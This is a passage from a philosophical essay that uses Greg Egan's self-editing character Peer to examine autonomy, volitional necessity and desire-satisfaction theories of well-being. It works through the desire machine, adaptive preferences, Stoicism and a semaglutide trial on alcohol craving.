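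On this view, people's limits make them who they are. Enríquez reports Frankfurt's example of Agamemnon, who changes his nature when he decides to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. He is still numerically the same man, but in an everyday sense he has become someone else.

Peer can look like an example of the emptiness Frankfurt describes. Near the end of the novel, he decides that he has been an endless series of people, each happy for private reasons. He proposes to stop pretending to be one person and become a thousand or a million people living at the same time. Kate tells him that this would just be dying. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, suggests that Peer may have crossed the line between transforming himself and dying, and thinks his earlier changes had already effectively annihilated Hawthorne. This may go too far, since Peer reflects earlier in the novel that his tricks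 with memory have only ever added to what he remembers, and that one person has always taken responsibility for the results.

Peer's power over his mind does not guarantee that he will end up like this. The mother in Frankfurt's example is able to sign the adoption papers, since her hand would move if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try. A mind with complete power over itself could be in the same position. If it edited out its love for someone, the edit would work, but it might be unable to bring itself to make the edit. It could get around this by first deleting its reluctance, but it would have to bring itself to make that edit too, and someone who finds an action unthinkable does not want to become able to do it.

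Volitional necessity can therefore survive in a mind with total power over itself, though perhaps not securely. Through desire surfing, a mind that would never deliberately delete its love in one step might make a series of smaller edits, each easy to accept, and find at the end that it no longer cares about losing that love.

It is hard to tell whether Peer's interest in Kate is what Frankfurt calls a volitional necessity, a limit on the will that a person cannot simply decide to have. Peer chose the interest as one of his few invariants, so it sounds like a setting he could change whenever he liked. But it could become a volitional necessity if he could no longer bring himself to change it.

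Some philosophers doubt that autonomy needs such limits. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues that people can care about something autonomously even if they could have come to care about something else. It argues that Frankfurt's case depends on particular psychological claims about which kinds of freedom undermine autonomy. If norms can guide what someone comes to care about, her cares need not be arbitrary just because she could have formed different ones. Peer could have taken up woodwork because he judged it worthwhile and still been free to choose opera. His vocations are arbitrary because he lets his exoself pick them at random and refuses to narrow the range. He could change that policy without losing any of his power.

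Enríquez finds a different difficulty in Frankfurt's view that the limits of a person's will determine who she is. Frankfurt also treats those limits as imposed by her own will, which leaves the puzzle of how her will can set them before it has any character. According to Enríquez, Frankfurt moved over several decades from the attitudes that people control most easily to those they control least, and finally accepted that some love is innate. Innate love gives the will a starting point, but it also means that a person's identity begins with something she did not choose.

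### Choosing what to choose by

Anyone who chooses a desire must base the choice on another desire. When Kate asks Peer to stow away with her, he cannot concentrate, so he selects "clarity" from his menu of mental states and makes the decision in that state. He was still confused when he selected clarity, though, and did so because he already wanted to think clearly. He could have chosen that desire too, but only by relying on another one.

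Galen Strawson uses a regress of this kind to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. You act as you do because of how you are, so to be ultimately responsible for your actions, you must be responsible for how you are, at least in certain mental respects. That requires having chosen to be that way, using some principles of choice. You must also be responsible for those principles, so you must have chosen them using earlier ones, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concludes that nobody can create themselves in the way ultimate responsibility requires.

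Even complete self-modification does not free Peer's choices from desires he did not choose. Let D0 be the desires Hawthorne had when he was scanned. Peer uses D0 to choose a new set, D1, then uses D1 to choose D2, and so on. After enough edits, he could have chosen every desire he now has, and none of Hawthorne's need remain. But he did not choose D0, and each later choice depends on it indirectly. On the skyscraper, Peer's memories of climbing seem to stretch back forever, but he made them in advance and has been there for only seven subjective minutes.

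The regress rules out choosing all one's desires from nothing. Someone could still replace them all one at a time, as sailors could replace every plank of a ship at sea if they always had enough planks to stand on. Peer's desires may still be real, and he may still have more control over them than other people have over theirs. No human chose their first desires either, yet people still distinguish those who have thought about what they want from those who haven't.

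Peer's random selections stop one part of the regress, because he does not need a desire that favours woodwork over opera when the exoself picks for him. He still needs a reason to use a random process, and his reason is that he wants to avoid being stuck on any one thing forever. He can claim this policy as his own choice more easily than he can claim his passion for table legs.

Frankfurt's theory faces a similar regress. If a desire is mine because I have a second-order desire in favour of it, what makes the second-order desire mine? Gary Watson asked why any of a person's desires should belong to her more than the others. As Greenspan explains, Frankfurt thinks the regress stops when a person is wholehearted, meaning she commits herself to a desire with no conflict at the higher level. This answer works less well for Peer, who could install wholeheartedness along with the desire. If he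 did, his lack of conflict wouldn't be evidence that the desire expressed anything else about him.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Five Books' *Books by Greg Egan*, thinks Egan's characters who can reset their values face "the existentialists' question in its purest form". Jean-Paul Sartre held that people create their values by choosing. In his best-known example, a young man in occupied France must either join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who depends on him. Sartre thought no moral rule could settle the matter and that the young man simply had to choose.

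Charles Taylor criticises this idea of radical choice in "Responsibility for Self", reprinted in Watson's anthology on free will. He argues that the young man is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him, and he did not create either claim by choosing it. If he had, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them dead. Taylor also doubts that a radical choice would really be a choice. If the young man relies on what he already finds important or attractive, he has not created his values, and if he relies on nothing, he merely throws himself one way or the other. Taylor does think people can rethink their deepest values, but only by trying to get clearer about what already matters to them.

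Taylor says the young man cannot get rid of his conflict simply by choosing to. Peer can, at least as far as his own feelings go. When Kate calls him away from the lathe, he misses the smell of wood dust and tells himself that love means making sacrifices. Kate later points out that he could choose to be glad he came. If he did, he would no longer feel that he was giving anything up. But even if the young man could delete his concern for his mother as easily, she would still need him. Deleting it would end his distress without settling whether he ought to stay with her.

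### Purposes made to order

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks whether people could have a real purpose in a world where technology had solved every practical problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that they could avoid feeling aimless by adjusting their brains to find anything profoundly meaningful. The worry is that this would be cheating, and that they would be wrong to find their lives meaningful. Bostrom offers a series of solutions for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

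Someone who objects only to inducing bliss directly could spend her life appreciating art. If she ran out of interesting art, she could slightly change what she found interesting. Peer takes this idea to an extreme when he tells Kate that, as a last resort, he could spend a hundred years contemplating the number one and the next hundred on the number two. He means it as a joke, or at least as a proof that he can never run out of interests. Kate says he might as well do it.

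Someone who wants a chance of failing could take up sport. A person can climb Everest on foot even if a machine could take her to the top, much as Peer turns each table leg on a lathe when he could presumably create a finished one instantly. The reviewer is not sure that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift. If the competitors had robot bodies, whoever had the best body would win.

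A stricter person might want to make a difference to someone else. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alter her own mind if she had to in order to keep the pledge. The climber would then have someone to save, and the first person would enjoy giving the climber a purpose. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky. The sadness would be real and the climb would end it, so the arrangement is not entirely fake. But the first person created the problem only so that the climber could solve it, and she could end it herself by giving up the pledge.

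Someone might want a purpose that nobody created for her benefit. According to the reviewer, the best Bostrom can suggest is religious ritual or something like it, such as honouring one's ancestors. For example, a woman's grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and a robot cannot do that for them. One advantage of this suggestion, which the reviewer does not mention, is that the grandmother is dead, so nobody can now edit her wish to make it easier to fulfil. The reviewer is more doubtful about religion, and asks how people could confess and atone if they could remove their sinfulness with technology.

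The reviewer much prefers a passing suggestion that utopia could include areas without its protections, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. Even there, a climber who kept her power over her own mind could stop caring whether she lived. To face the same stakes as human climbers, she would need to leave that power behind too.

Peer has at least one purpose that he did not invent. When the Elysians vanish, Kate tells him that she cannot live without other people and cannot rewire herself to be happy the way he does. He offers to become a whole nation partly to give her company and partly to take his philosophy to its final step. He could delete his wish to help her, but she would still be lonely.

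## The desire machine: being made to want whatever happens

Peer's exoself installs one passion at a time, and he still needs timber and a working lathe to satisfy it. A more drastic edit would make him want everything to be exactly as it is, including the split table leg and Kate's absence. In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) asks whether such a change would be good for the person who undergoes it. The question is hardest for the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being.

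### Two machines

Forrester's thought experiment is a counterpart to Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine, which could simulate any experience a person wanted. A lonely woman who plugged in would seem to spend her evenings among friends and would enjoy them enormously, though nobody would be there. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so they have to say that plugging in would be good for her. Most people think it would not be. Desire theorists can explain why, since she wanted friends and the machine gives her only the impression of having them.

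This explanation may not hold. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, acknowledges an argument by Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg that life in the experience machine might satisfy more desires overall than life outside. If the woman also wants excitement and peace of mind, the machine really gives her both, and satisfying those two desires could outweigh frustrating her desire for friends.

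In the desire machine, a minor operation makes the woman desire everything that happens. She then goes back to her ordinary life, still alone but now wanting to be. If it rains, she wants rain, and if she loses her job, she wants that too. Nothing deceives her, and the world satisfies every desire she has. In Forrester's telling, she stops trying to change anything because she approves of it all, and she slides into a pitiable lethargy.

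Hedonism and the desire theory therefore both imply that entering the machine would be good for the woman, because her pleasure and the satisfaction of her desires would be real. Forrester thinks it clearly would not be good for her. He is asking only about her own well-being, so it does not matter here whether her apathy would let other people down.

A desire theorist could deny that the machine produces desires. On action-based theories, wanting to be alone involves a disposition to do something about unwelcome company. But the woman would want a visitor there if he turned up and want him gone if he left, so she has no disposition to bring about one outcome rather than the other. This reply has some force, but it relies on a disputed theory of desire. If desires are instead dispositions to feel pleasure, the woman does have them, because she is glad of whatever happens.

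People's desires change throughout their lives, and Forrester asks what standard to use in judging whether a change is good. One possible standard is the desires the person had before the change. But people tend to bring about what they want, so someone who loses a desire becomes less likely to get its object. Judged by her old desires, almost any change would be a mistake, including a child's giving up the wish to be an astronaut. The other possible standard is the desires she has afterwards. Suppose she could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Either change would be good by the standard of the desire it produced, but woodworking is much easier to arrange, which seems to make it the better thing to want. If desires that are easier to satisfy are better to have, the best are those that the world already satisfies, and these are the only desires the machine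 produces. Adaptive preferences, which shift to suit what is available, are a milder and more familiar change of the same kind.

### Creating desires in order to satisfy them

The same difficulty arises with a single desire. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit promises you an ample supply of the drug. You would rather not be an addict, but that wish is much weaker than the desire you satisfy every morning. If the total amount of desire satisfaction determines how well your life goes, Parfit has made your life better. He finds this conclusion implausible.

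In a simpler example from Christoph Fehige, someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman called Kate (not Egan's character) a pill that makes her wish that the tree were red. It is hard to believe this does her a favour.

In 1989 Brian Barry drew a distinction that helps with these cases, in reply to John Rawls. Rawls had objected that anyone who values desire satisfaction must be ready to give up her attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction overall. Barry answered that this misreads the idea, because someone can think it good that people get what they actually want and still be neutral about creating new desires in order to satisfy them. He compared this with the view in population ethics that we should make people happy but need not create happy people.

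The view Rawls attacked is now called the proactive view. It holds that gaining a new, satisfied desire is itself a benefit. The reactive view, which Barry preferred, holds that people benefit only from satisfying desires they already have.

There are good arguments for the proactive view. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, imagines someone who sticks to food that barely excites him, though he would love an unfamiliar cuisine if he tried it. Trying it seems good for him, even though he doesn't want to. The proactive view can also explain why death would be bad for a teenager who gives no thought to his future, because he would miss the satisfaction of desires he has yet to acquire. And if giving someone a desire she cannot satisfy harms her, it is odd to deny that giving her one she can satisfy benefits her.

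The reactive view fits better with the idea that the world should come to match our desires. If Nora believed her tea tin was empty and threw out the tea to make the belief true, she would have misunderstood what beliefs are for. Someone who acquires desires because the world already satisfies them seems to make the opposite mistake.

Yet the reactive view conflicts with two principles that even its supporters will find hard to give up. According to Post-Acquisition Benefit, once a person has a desire, getting what she wants benefits her, wherever the desire came from. After Kate has taken her pill, it is better for her if the tree stays red than if a council worker scrubs off the paint. According to Bystander Benefit, someone who knows that a person will acquire a desire, and has no control over whether she does, benefits her by bringing about what she will want. Suppose a gardener learns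 that somebody is about to slip Kate the pill while the tree is still green. If he paints the tree red in time, he benefits her.

If the red tree is good for Kate once she wants it, her life contains a good it would have lacked without the pill, so the pill seems to have benefited her after all. A reactive theorist could ignore desires with the wrong sort of cause, but then whether the paint stays on makes no difference to Kate's welfare. The theorist could instead ignore future desires, but then the gardener does Kate no good, and nobody benefits from saving for things they will want only when they are old.

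A more ingenious proposal makes well-being relative to whoever is judging it. While Kate is deciding whether to create a desire, satisfying it does not count as a benefit from her point of view, because the desire depends on her choice. It does count from the gardener's point of view, and from hers once she has chosen. The drawback is that Kate has no single level of well-being. The proposal has a worse result for a mind with complete power over itself. Every desire it will have tomorrow depends on what it does today, so satisfying those desires would not count as a benefit from its present point of view, and it would have no self-interested reason to provide for them.

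### A ledger

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) gives the simplest scoring rule for a desire theory. Each satisfied desire adds its strength to a person's well-being, and each frustrated desire subtracts its strength. The rule counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake.

Fehige would score the same desires differently. On his view, antifrustrationism, frustrated desires are bad for a person and satisfied ones are merely not bad. Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which each new desire is a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit, so nobody is ever in credit. Fehige can therefore accept both principles about Kate, since the pill creates a debit and the red paint cancels it.

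Suppose the lonely mind has just one desire, for company, with a strength of 10. It can find company, stay lonely, delete the desire, swap it for an equally strong desire that the world already satisfies, or keep the desire for company and add ten satisfied desires, each of strength 10. The table leaves out how long each desire lasts.

| What the mind does | Proactive view | Antifrustrationism | Reactive view, ignoring lost desires | Reactive view, counting lost desires |
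|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds company | +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Stays lonely | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Deletes the desire | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Swaps it for a satisfied one | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Keeps it and adds ten satisfied ones | +90 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

On the proactive view, the mind should prioritize adding the ten desires over finding company, because adding them scores 80 points more. The desires could be as trivial as wanting the moon to keep orbiting the earth. The mind could also add a thousand of them, or raise the strength of each to 1,000, since the scoring rule sets no limit. The desire machine, which makes a mind want whatever happens, is close to the extreme case.

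Antifrustrationism gives the mind no reason to add desires. If the mind wants company, then finding company, deleting the desire and swapping it for one that is already satisfied all score 0, so it might as well do whichever is easiest. A mind with no desires does as well as one that gets everything it wants. Fehige accepts that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a life with any unmet desire is worse. His view also gives no one a reason to stay out of the desire machine, which removes every frustration and so scores 0, the highest score the theory allows.

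On the reactive view, the ten new desires add nothing, and a mind that adds them is as badly off as one that stays lonely. Whether deleting the frustrated desire helps depends on whether a desire can still count after its owner has lost it. Heathwood requires the desire and its object to exist at the same time. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when she no longer cares, has not satisfied her desire. By the same reasoning, a desire is no longer frustrated once it is deleted, so deleting it scores 0.

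Parfit discusses the Success Theory, a version of the desire theory that counts people's past desires about their own lives. Suppose a father badly wants to be a successful parent, and after his death his children's lives go wrong because of his mistakes. Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should say that the father had a worse life. If a desire can count after its owner has died, it can presumably count after its owner has removed it. The mind then scores −10 whether it deletes the desire or swaps it. The scores for the other two views also assume that lost desires do not count. If lost desires did count, deleting would score −10 on both views, while swapping would score 0 on the proactive view and −10 under antifrustrationism.

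The answer may depend on the desire. Mariqueo-Russell, who stays neutral about lost desires, mentions a suggestion by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that some desires are conditional and lapse when the condition fails, neither satisfied nor frustrated. The mind may want company only on condition that it goes on wanting it, in which case the desire lapses when deleted. But if it wants a sick friend to recover whether or not it still cares by then, deleting that desire does not make it lapse.

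Lost desires also affect what the reactive view implies about the desire machine. Suppose a woman has three satisfied desires and two unmet ones, each of strength 10, so that she scores +10 outside the machine. The machine removes the two unmet desires and leaves the other three in place. Even if none of her new desires counts, she now scores +30, unless the two she has lost still count against her. If they do, she stays at +10, and she may soon lose some of what she had because of her lethargy. So a reactive theorist must count the desires the machine removes as well as exclude the ones it creates.

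### Swapping one life for another

Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers to replace almost everything you care about. You would live in a city that does not appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to know and a career that does not interest you. You would never see your present friends or family again. A pill would gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life, and the new life would satisfy far more of the desires you come to have than the old one would.

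Heathwood would turn the offer down, yet he believes the new life would be better for him. He judges each life by the desires he would have while living it. Judging both by his present desires would favour the old life, but it would also favour the dull food he is used to. By that standard, the new life would also be worse for him if he refused it and better if he accepted it. He does not think refusing would be irrational, though he leaves open what would make it rational. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online post about a similar pill, argues instead that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would rather honour her present attachments, even if it raised her lifetime satisfaction.

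*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) discusses a smaller swap. Faith, a character borrowed from Dale Dorsey, is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has only the final tests left. She could instead take a pill that replaces this ambition with an equally strong desire to be an Air Force pilot. The desire theory seems to rate the two options equally, though most people think she should take the tests. Dorsey answers that her self-interested reasons come from what she already wants, not from how well off each option would leave her. Yu objects that people would then never have a self-interested reason to change a desire. A man who strongly wants to be taller but can't be surely has such a reason to want to be the height he is.

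Yu thinks Faith's options only look equal because the story leaves out some of her desires. She probably also wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, or to avoid changing her mind by artificial means. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut then scores 8, and taking the pill scores 5 − 3 = 2. If the pill also gives her a desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, taking it scores 5. If that extra desire has a strength of 6, the options tie at 8. Yu accepts the tie, but suggests that self-respect may still give Faith a reason to become an astronaut, separate from her well-being.

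This defence relies only on the subject's own desires, so a desire theorist can accept it while giving up almost nothing. It works much less well against complete self-modification, because a mind that designs its own pills can set the extra desire at 60 instead of 6 and delete the hidden desires that would have held it back.

### Coherent desires

Someone who accepts that only a person's own desires matter can still ask whether a new desire coheres with her others. For example, she should not want two incompatible things, or want something while wanting to lose that desire, and she should want the means to her ends. A change of desire might then be rational if it makes her desires more coherent, starting from the ones she has now. The desire machine would fail this test because it replaces most of her desires all at once.

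Forrester rejects this reply. When people make their beliefs more coherent, observation keeps supplying new material from outside, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires. Dorsey suggests the judgements people make about a life from living it, but someone who had lived with the machine's desires would judge that life excellent. Coherence is also too easy to achieve. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia cohered with his other desires. An adult's desires are also hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, yet nothing went wrong as she grew up.

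Forrester's last objection is that coherence could at most show that nobody ought to enter the machine. It could not show that people who have entered are badly off, because they still have more satisfied desires than anyone else. The desire theorist would then have to say that self-interested people ought not to do what would make them better off.

A self-modifying mind could also get around the test by changing its desires gradually. In Suber's desire surfing, each edit serves a desire the machine already has. A mind that wanted a little less frustration could make itself slightly easier to please, and repeat this until it wanted whatever happened.

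### Desires about one's life as a whole

Parfit answers the drug case by counting only what he calls global desires, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to stop. On a global theory these preferences decide the case, and the morning cravings don't count because you have already taken them into account.

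Parfit considers a simpler rule, which ignores any desire that a person would prefer not to have. The rule fails for someone who is in great pain and wants it to stop. She would prefer not to have this desire, because on Parfit's account she would not be in pain without it. Ignoring the desire would therefore imply that her pain is not bad for her.

Parfit also thinks that adding up local satisfactions gives the wrong answer about how long to live. He would rather have fifty superb years than an indefinitely long life barely worth living, although the small satisfactions of the long life would eventually add up to more. Heathwood replies that doubling the length of a life while making each year about 5 per cent less good seems an improvement, and enough of these changes lead to the long, drab life. This argument supports adding up satisfactions over time, but it does not show that a mind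 benefits from many trivial desires at once.

Heathwood also doubts that Parfit's drug case is possible as described. It is hard to imagine strongly wanting an injection, knowing that you are getting it, and feeling no pleasure, especially on Parfit's own theory, which says that an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Parfit has done little more than a friend who introduces you to a food that you then crave and get every day. Your wish not to be addicted might then be like the guilt that a severe religious upbringing can attach to innocent pleasures.

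On a global theory, how well a person's life goes still depends on her own desires, though ordinary ones, such as Nora's desire for tea, don't count directly. But the theory gives no reason to stay out of the desire machine. Parfit's addict wishes she could stop, whereas the woman who has been through the machine wants everything that happens to her, including the whole course of her life, so her global desires are as well satisfied as all the others.

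### Stable desires

Mariqueo-Russell would give more weight to desires that last. For a minute, an enraged driver may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a novelist wants to finish a book on any one day in ten years. If only a desire's strength when it is satisfied counts, shouting benefits the driver more than finishing benefits the novelist. Mariqueo-Russell proposes taking a desire's average strength over its lifetime and increasing it according to how long the person has the desire. Each extra year would add less than the one before, so that weak old desires do not overwhelm strong new ones.

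Giving long-held desires more weight slows the mind's progress towards the desire machine but doesn't stop it. Suppose a satisfied desire scores 10 after a day, 20 after a year and 30 after ten years, and an unmet desire subtracts the same amount. The lonely mind has wanted company for ten years, so finding it scores 30. A desire the mind acquired this morning scores only 10, so swapping the old desire for a new one looks like a bad choice. But ten new satisfied desires score 100 on their first day, so the total is +70 even if the old desire is unmet and scores −30. If the new desires last ten years, their score triples too.

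The theory has other drawbacks, some of which Mariqueo-Russell concedes. It is more complicated, and it implies that someone who wants to go for a run at any time today would benefit more by waiting until evening. Waiting to drink when thirsty is different because it frustrates the desire to be rid of the discomfort. A desire that grew from weak to strong also counts the same as one that faded from strong to weak, if their average strength and duration are equal. What benefits a person still depends on her own desires, but their current strength can matter less than their average strength over time.

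Mariqueo-Russell admits it is counterintuitive that satisfying the craving for Parfit's drug benefits the addict, but trusts intuitions about such extreme cases less than intuitions about real addictions, which do plenty of other harm. Most people in the addict's position would also want to be free of the craving, and frustrating that desire could make the addiction bad for them overall, but a mind that could edit itself could make sure it never had that desire.

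### Fitting desires

Forrester concludes that desire theorists need a standard independent of the subject's desires. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. He argues that a desire represents its object as good, and is likewise fitting to the extent that the object is desirable. A satisfied desire then adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting it is. The woman who has been through the machine desires complacency and every injustice in the world, so her satisfied desires do her little good.

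This is the only one of these repairs meant to show that she is worse off, and it requires the largest concession. Forrester admits that it abandons pure subjectivism, because some desires now count for less however strongly a person holds them. Heathwood would disagree. He imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one happily listening to Muzak and the other to Mozart, with equally strong desires for what they are hearing. He sees no reason to think the first twin is worse off, even if Mozart may be more worthy of desire. Lives can be good or bad in ways other than well-being, such as in dignity or achievement, and he thinks these explain why we look down on some contented lives.

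Heathwood's approach would let a desire theorist say that the woman is well off but has become contemptible. Forrester himself says she is pitiable because of the kind of person she has become, which sounds at least as much like a judgement of her character as of her well-being. But many people would refuse the operation for their own sake, or for the sake of a child they loved, and would be surprised to hear that they were turning down a benefit.

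Even if Forrester is right about fittingness, his weighting may not be enough. He allows that satisfying an unfitting desire can still do a person some good. Suppose the lonely mind's desire for company has a strength of 10 and a fittingness of 0.9, so that finding company scores 9. An equally strong desire that some pebble stay where it is might have a fittingness of 0.01, so that satisfying it scores 0.1. Ninety-one such desires would together outscore finding company, and the machine supplies countless of them. To prevent this, Forrester would have to give some desires zero or negative weight, or limit how much trivial ones can add up to.

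Forrester also makes fittingness depend partly on who has the desire. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food but not for him to want it. This softens the break with subjectivism, because the standard need not be the same for everyone. But if dog food suits the dog because of what dogs are like, a mind that could change its nature might also change which desires were fitting for it. The lonely mind could rewrite its nature until solitude suited it, and then want solitude. To rule this out, he would have to base fittingness on something the mind could not edit, and the standard would then depend even less on the mind itself.

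## The fox, the Stoic and the treated patient: removing a desire

The desire machine gives a woman countless new desires, but most people who are unhappy about something they can't have would settle for no longer wanting it. This sometimes happens, as when a clerk stops hoping for promotion or a drinker takes a drug and loses interest in wine. The drinker has probably solved a problem, and the clerk may have too. But the clerk may instead have given up something he should have had and stopped noticing that he lacks it.

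### The fox

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and wrongly decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster borrowed the story for *Sour Grapes* (1983). If the fox had instead stopped wanting the grapes without forming a false belief, he would have had what Elster calls an adaptive preference.

Elster attacks utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. Elster replies that the fox thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him.

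As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster thinks this adaptation happens without the person's awareness, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people set out to change what they want. Suppose a runner's knees give out. If she is a planner, she admits that she will miss running, takes up swimming, and works at enjoying it until she does. If she is more like the fox, she begins to think that runners are dull, without knowing why.

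Elster expects a planner to think better of the options she has, rather than worse of the ones she lacks, as the fox does. He also distinguishes adapting from learning by what happens when circumstances change back. Someone who prefers the country while she lives there and the city once she has moved has only adapted. If she returns to the country and still prefers the city, she has probably learnt something about what she likes.

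*Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The runner who now despises running may still admire endurance and love fresh air, so her contempt fits badly with her other values. This test is too easy to pass, as Forrester says of coherence in general, at least for a mind that can edit all its desires.

*Desire's Own Reasons* gives another account of what is wrong with the fox, based on the difference between a desire being satisfied and a person being satisfied. If Nora wants an ice cream and gets it, her desire is satisfied even if the ice cream disappoints her. Disappointments tend to weaken a desire, and pleasant surprises tend to strengthen it. Imagination can do the same, so someone who dwells on the unappealing side of a food she craves will usually crave it less. The paper concludes that the reasons which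 properly bear on a desire are facts that explain why its object would satisfy the person. The height of the vine has no bearing on whether the grapes would satisfy the fox, so it gives him no reason of this kind to stop wanting them. He may still have a good practical reason to stop, since wanting them is unpleasant.

### The Stoic

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy in the first and second centuries, recommended deliberately giving up many desires. His *Handbook* begins by separating what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what is not, such as our bodies, possessions and reputations. Nobody can thwart a person who wants only what is up to her. Epictetus also advises wishing for things to happen as they do happen, which closely resembles the case for using the desire machine.

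Unlike the woman in the machine, a Stoic has an argument. He believes only virtue is good, and that health, money and company are merely worth choosing when available. If he is right, someone who stops craving company as though her happiness depended on it has corrected an error, and the change is more like learning than like an operation.

The Stoic also keeps trying to change the world. Cicero compares him to an archer who does everything he can to shoot straight, but whose aim is to shoot well, whether or not he hits the target. The Stoic will send for a doctor when his friend is ill, but his peace of mind does not depend on whether the friend recovers. The woman in Forrester's thought experiment would be equally pleased with recovery and death, so she has no reason to send for a doctor.

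Much depends on whether the Stoic is right about what is good. Epictetus tells parents to remind themselves, when they kiss a child, that the child is mortal, so that they will not be distraught if the child dies. Many people would say that a parent who succeeded had lost something, however calm she was and however carefully she had reasoned. She would not have deceived herself as the fox does, but she could still be mistaken. Character planning protects people from changing without realizing it, but not from acting on bad arguments.

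### People who stop wanting what they lack

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raise a different objection to adaptive preferences. Their capability approach judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum describes women in a poor part of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, because they had never known anything else. An official who asked only how satisfied they were might have sent the money elsewhere.

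This objection holds even if the women know how their wishes changed. Suppose one of them reads Epictetus, decides that longing for clean water only makes her miserable, and trains herself out of it. She has planned her character, and she may well have been wise to do so if no water was coming. But the dirty water will still make her ill, so her peace of mind, though admirable, is a very poor reason for the official to take her village off his list.

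Taken too far, though, the objection would let outsiders dismiss anybody's contentment. Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person who has them appraises them. The runner who took up swimming can think about how she came to love it and be glad that she does. Elizabeth Barnes makes a related point about disability. Many disabled people say they are happy as they are, and others often explain this away as adaptation. Barnes replies that this explanation assumes that being disabled is bad for a person, which is the point in dispute.

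Bruckner's test works for people because their appraisals are partly independent of the preferences they appraise. The women in Nussbaum's example could learn how other villages lived and then become angry. The runner could think again and regret giving up on a knee operation. But a mind that can change everything about itself could always pass the test by installing approval of a new preference along with the preference, just as Peer could install wholeheartedness.

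### Deleting a desire with full knowledge

Suppose the lonely mind knows exactly what company would be like and how likely it is to find any. It deletes its desire for company and keeps a copy of the old code so it can undo the edit. By Elster's standard, this is clearly character planning. The mind made the change knowingly and could have chosen otherwise, so the deletion seems as autonomous as any other decision it makes.

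Whether the mind is better off without its desire for friends depends largely on what else it could have done. If it is the only mind in existence, the desire caused it pain and could never have been satisfied, so removing it takes away very little. If the mind is shy and has potential friends nearby, deleting the desire also removes the discomfort that might have pushed it to approach them. Even if friendship is good for the mind whether or not it wants it, only the second edit deprives it of something it could have had. Fehige's antifrustrationism implies that there is no loss in either case.

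A mind that deletes its desire for company may never reverse the edit, even if it can, because it may no longer have a motive to run the old code. It could avoid this problem by arranging for the desire to return automatically, much as Suber suggests putting a time limit on risky edits. It might want company again for one week each year and then decide whether to repeat the deletion, or it could set the desire to return whenever a friend becomes available. With the second arrangement, its preferences would follow its circumstances in both directions, which Elster treats as a sign of mere adaptation in the person who moves between country and city. Here it looks like good planning, because the mind would lose the desire only while the desire was useless.

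### Drinkers who want less

No one can delete a desire at will, but some drugs weaken one. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1, and people taking it for their weight began to report losing interest in alcohol. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested this on 48 adults, excluding anyone who was seeking treatment or actively trying to drink less. Half received weekly low-dose injections of semaglutide for nine weeks, and half received a placebo. Neither the participants nor the investigators knew who was getting which.

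Participants taking semaglutide reported less craving than those on placebo, a medium-sized effect, and had fewer drinks on days when they drank. They did not drink on fewer days, and their average drinks per calendar day did not fall significantly more than in the placebo group. In a laboratory session near the end of the study, the researchers offered each person their favourite drink, paid them to delay starting for up to 50 minutes, and then let them drink for two hours. The semaglutide group drank less, but the drug made no difference to whether people drank or how long they waited. Only 25 participants had complete data on how much they drank in these sessions, so that result is fairly tentative.

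Hendershot and colleagues point out that these people drank less without trying to. They resemble the fox in this, since his desire also faded through a process he did not direct. But they had given informed consent to the trial, and they could still get alcohol. A person can therefore agree openly to a change that then happens without her effort, and so could a mind that runs a file to remove a craving.

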